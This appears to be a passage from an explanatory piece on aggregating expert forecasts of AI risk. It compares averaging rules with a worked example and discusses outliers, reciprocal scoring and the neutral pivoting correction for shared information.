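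Organisers could weight experts by how well they have agreed with everyone else, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. Zahorodnii and colleagues tried this with the neuroscience reviewers. The weights reduced the average squared error in predicting the community's score for a paper from 0.055 to 0.046. Reviewers whose own papers had scored well were no better than others at predicting the community's score, which is a reason not to choose a panel by reputation. But the weights improve predictions of what the group thinks, and this method would give less weight to a reviewer who saw something the group had missed.

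### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

Even with equal weights, the organisers must choose how to average. To take the geometric mean of odds, they convert each expert's probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiply the n experts' odds together, take the nth root, and convert the result back to a probability.

Suppose five forecasters estimate the chance that a new AI capability leads to a major disaster. Four say 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4%, and the fifth says 50%.

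| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4%, 50% | 11.5% | 2% | 3.3% |
| The same without the 50% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| The 50% becomes 90% | 19.5% | 2% | 5.0% |
| The 0.5% becomes 0.0001% | 11.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest forecast. The median stays the same if the highest and lowest forecasts become more extreme. The geometric mean of odds is less sensitive than the mean to one very high forecast, but much more sensitive to a very low one. A single forecaster who is almost certain that nothing will happen can reduce the geometric mean by four-fifths, and one who forecasts exactly zero reduces it to zero.

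Each rule suits a different explanation of why the forecasters differ. If they all have the same evidence and misjudge it at random, by factors as likely to be too high as too low, the geometric mean of odds cancels the errors well. If some misread the question or made a typing error, the median is safest. If they have different theories about AI and the organisers cannot tell which is right, the mean is the natural choice. Giving each of the five theories a one-in-five chance of being correct makes the probability of disaster 11.5%, and the theory behind the 50% forecast contributes 10 percentage points of that.

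How the organisers should treat an outlier depends on whether it is a mistake or a minority view. They can check by asking the forecaster to explain the number and to answer again a few weeks later without seeing the first answer. The forecaster who gave the outlier in the conditional trees study had given a far lower score two months earlier, which suggests noise or a change of mind. An outlier is more likely to be a real minority view if the forecaster gives a similar answer the second time, if it fits their answers to related questions, and if it rests on evidence that the others have not considered. Removing such a forecast would make the panel look more certain than it is, so the organisers should report it separately, whichever average they use.

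Adding experts to a panel may not make the mean of their forecasts any more stable when the quantity has no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage they cause. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that errors in experts' single-number forecasts appear to be very "fat-tailed", meaning that enormous errors are much more common than under a bell curve. In simulations, the average of such numbers may never settle, because one new extreme value can outweigh all the earlier values.

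If experts give only labels, the organisers have to choose how many votes make a result "significant". Suppose each of five experts independently notices half of the important results and wrongly flags 5% of the routine ones. Requiring three votes still catches only half of the important results, though it almost eliminates false alarms. Acting on a single vote catches 97% of the important results but also flags 23% of the routine ones. The low threshold makes sense for deciding what to examine more closely, and the high one for decisions that are hard to reverse.

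### Scoring forecasters by their predictions of one another

Rewards for accuracy do not work well when the outcome is decades away. *Reciprocal scoring* instead rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might produce honest forecasts because, if forecasters cannot coordinate and each expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the obvious one to converge on.

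In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and rewarded others for predicting the real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to think as carefully as ordinary scoring does, but it does not establish that the method works for events in 2100, on which nobody has had any feedback.

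In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using such methods for other judgments that have no objective answer, including how informative a question is. Organisers could apply reciprocal scoring to judgments of significance by asking experts to predict how much a second panel would change its risk estimate after a new AI result.

The main objection is that the method rewards conformity. A forecaster might have unusual evidence that a risk is 20% but expect the others to say 2%. If the penalty is the squared distance from the group's median, the forecaster would expect no penalty for saying 2% and a penalty of 0.032 for saying 20%, and so does best by ignoring the evidence when making the forecast. If several people have such evidence and all reason this way, the group will stay at 2%.

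The argument that forecasters trying to match one another will converge on the accurate answer is also weaker for AI risk than for most subjects, because well-known estimates from earlier surveys give them another number to converge on, whether or not they believe it. The experiment with checkable questions does not remove this worry, because an average over many ordinary questions can hide failures on the few where one person knows something important. Organisers can reduce the harm by asking forecasters for both their own belief and a prediction of what others will say, and by rewarding people who share evidence that changes others' forecasts.

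With both numbers, organisers can also try to correct for information that all the experts share. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) notes that the bias from shared information does not shrink as a crowd grows, and proposes this estimate:

corrected forecast = 3 × average forecast − 2 × average prediction of the others' forecasts

If experts give a risk of 20% on average but expect their colleagues to say 15%, the corrected forecast is 30%. The reasoning is that people base their predictions of others' forecasts mostly on what everyone knows. When their own forecasts are higher, their private evidence probably supports a higher figure, and a plain average gives that evidence too little weight.

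The correction fails if people misjudge their colleagues for some other reason. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk did so in the 2022 tournament. If a panel's average forecast is 10% and its members wrongly expect the others to say 14%, the formula gives 2%. For very small risks, it can give a negative probability. An average forecast of 1% and an average prediction of 2% for the others' forecasts produce −1%.
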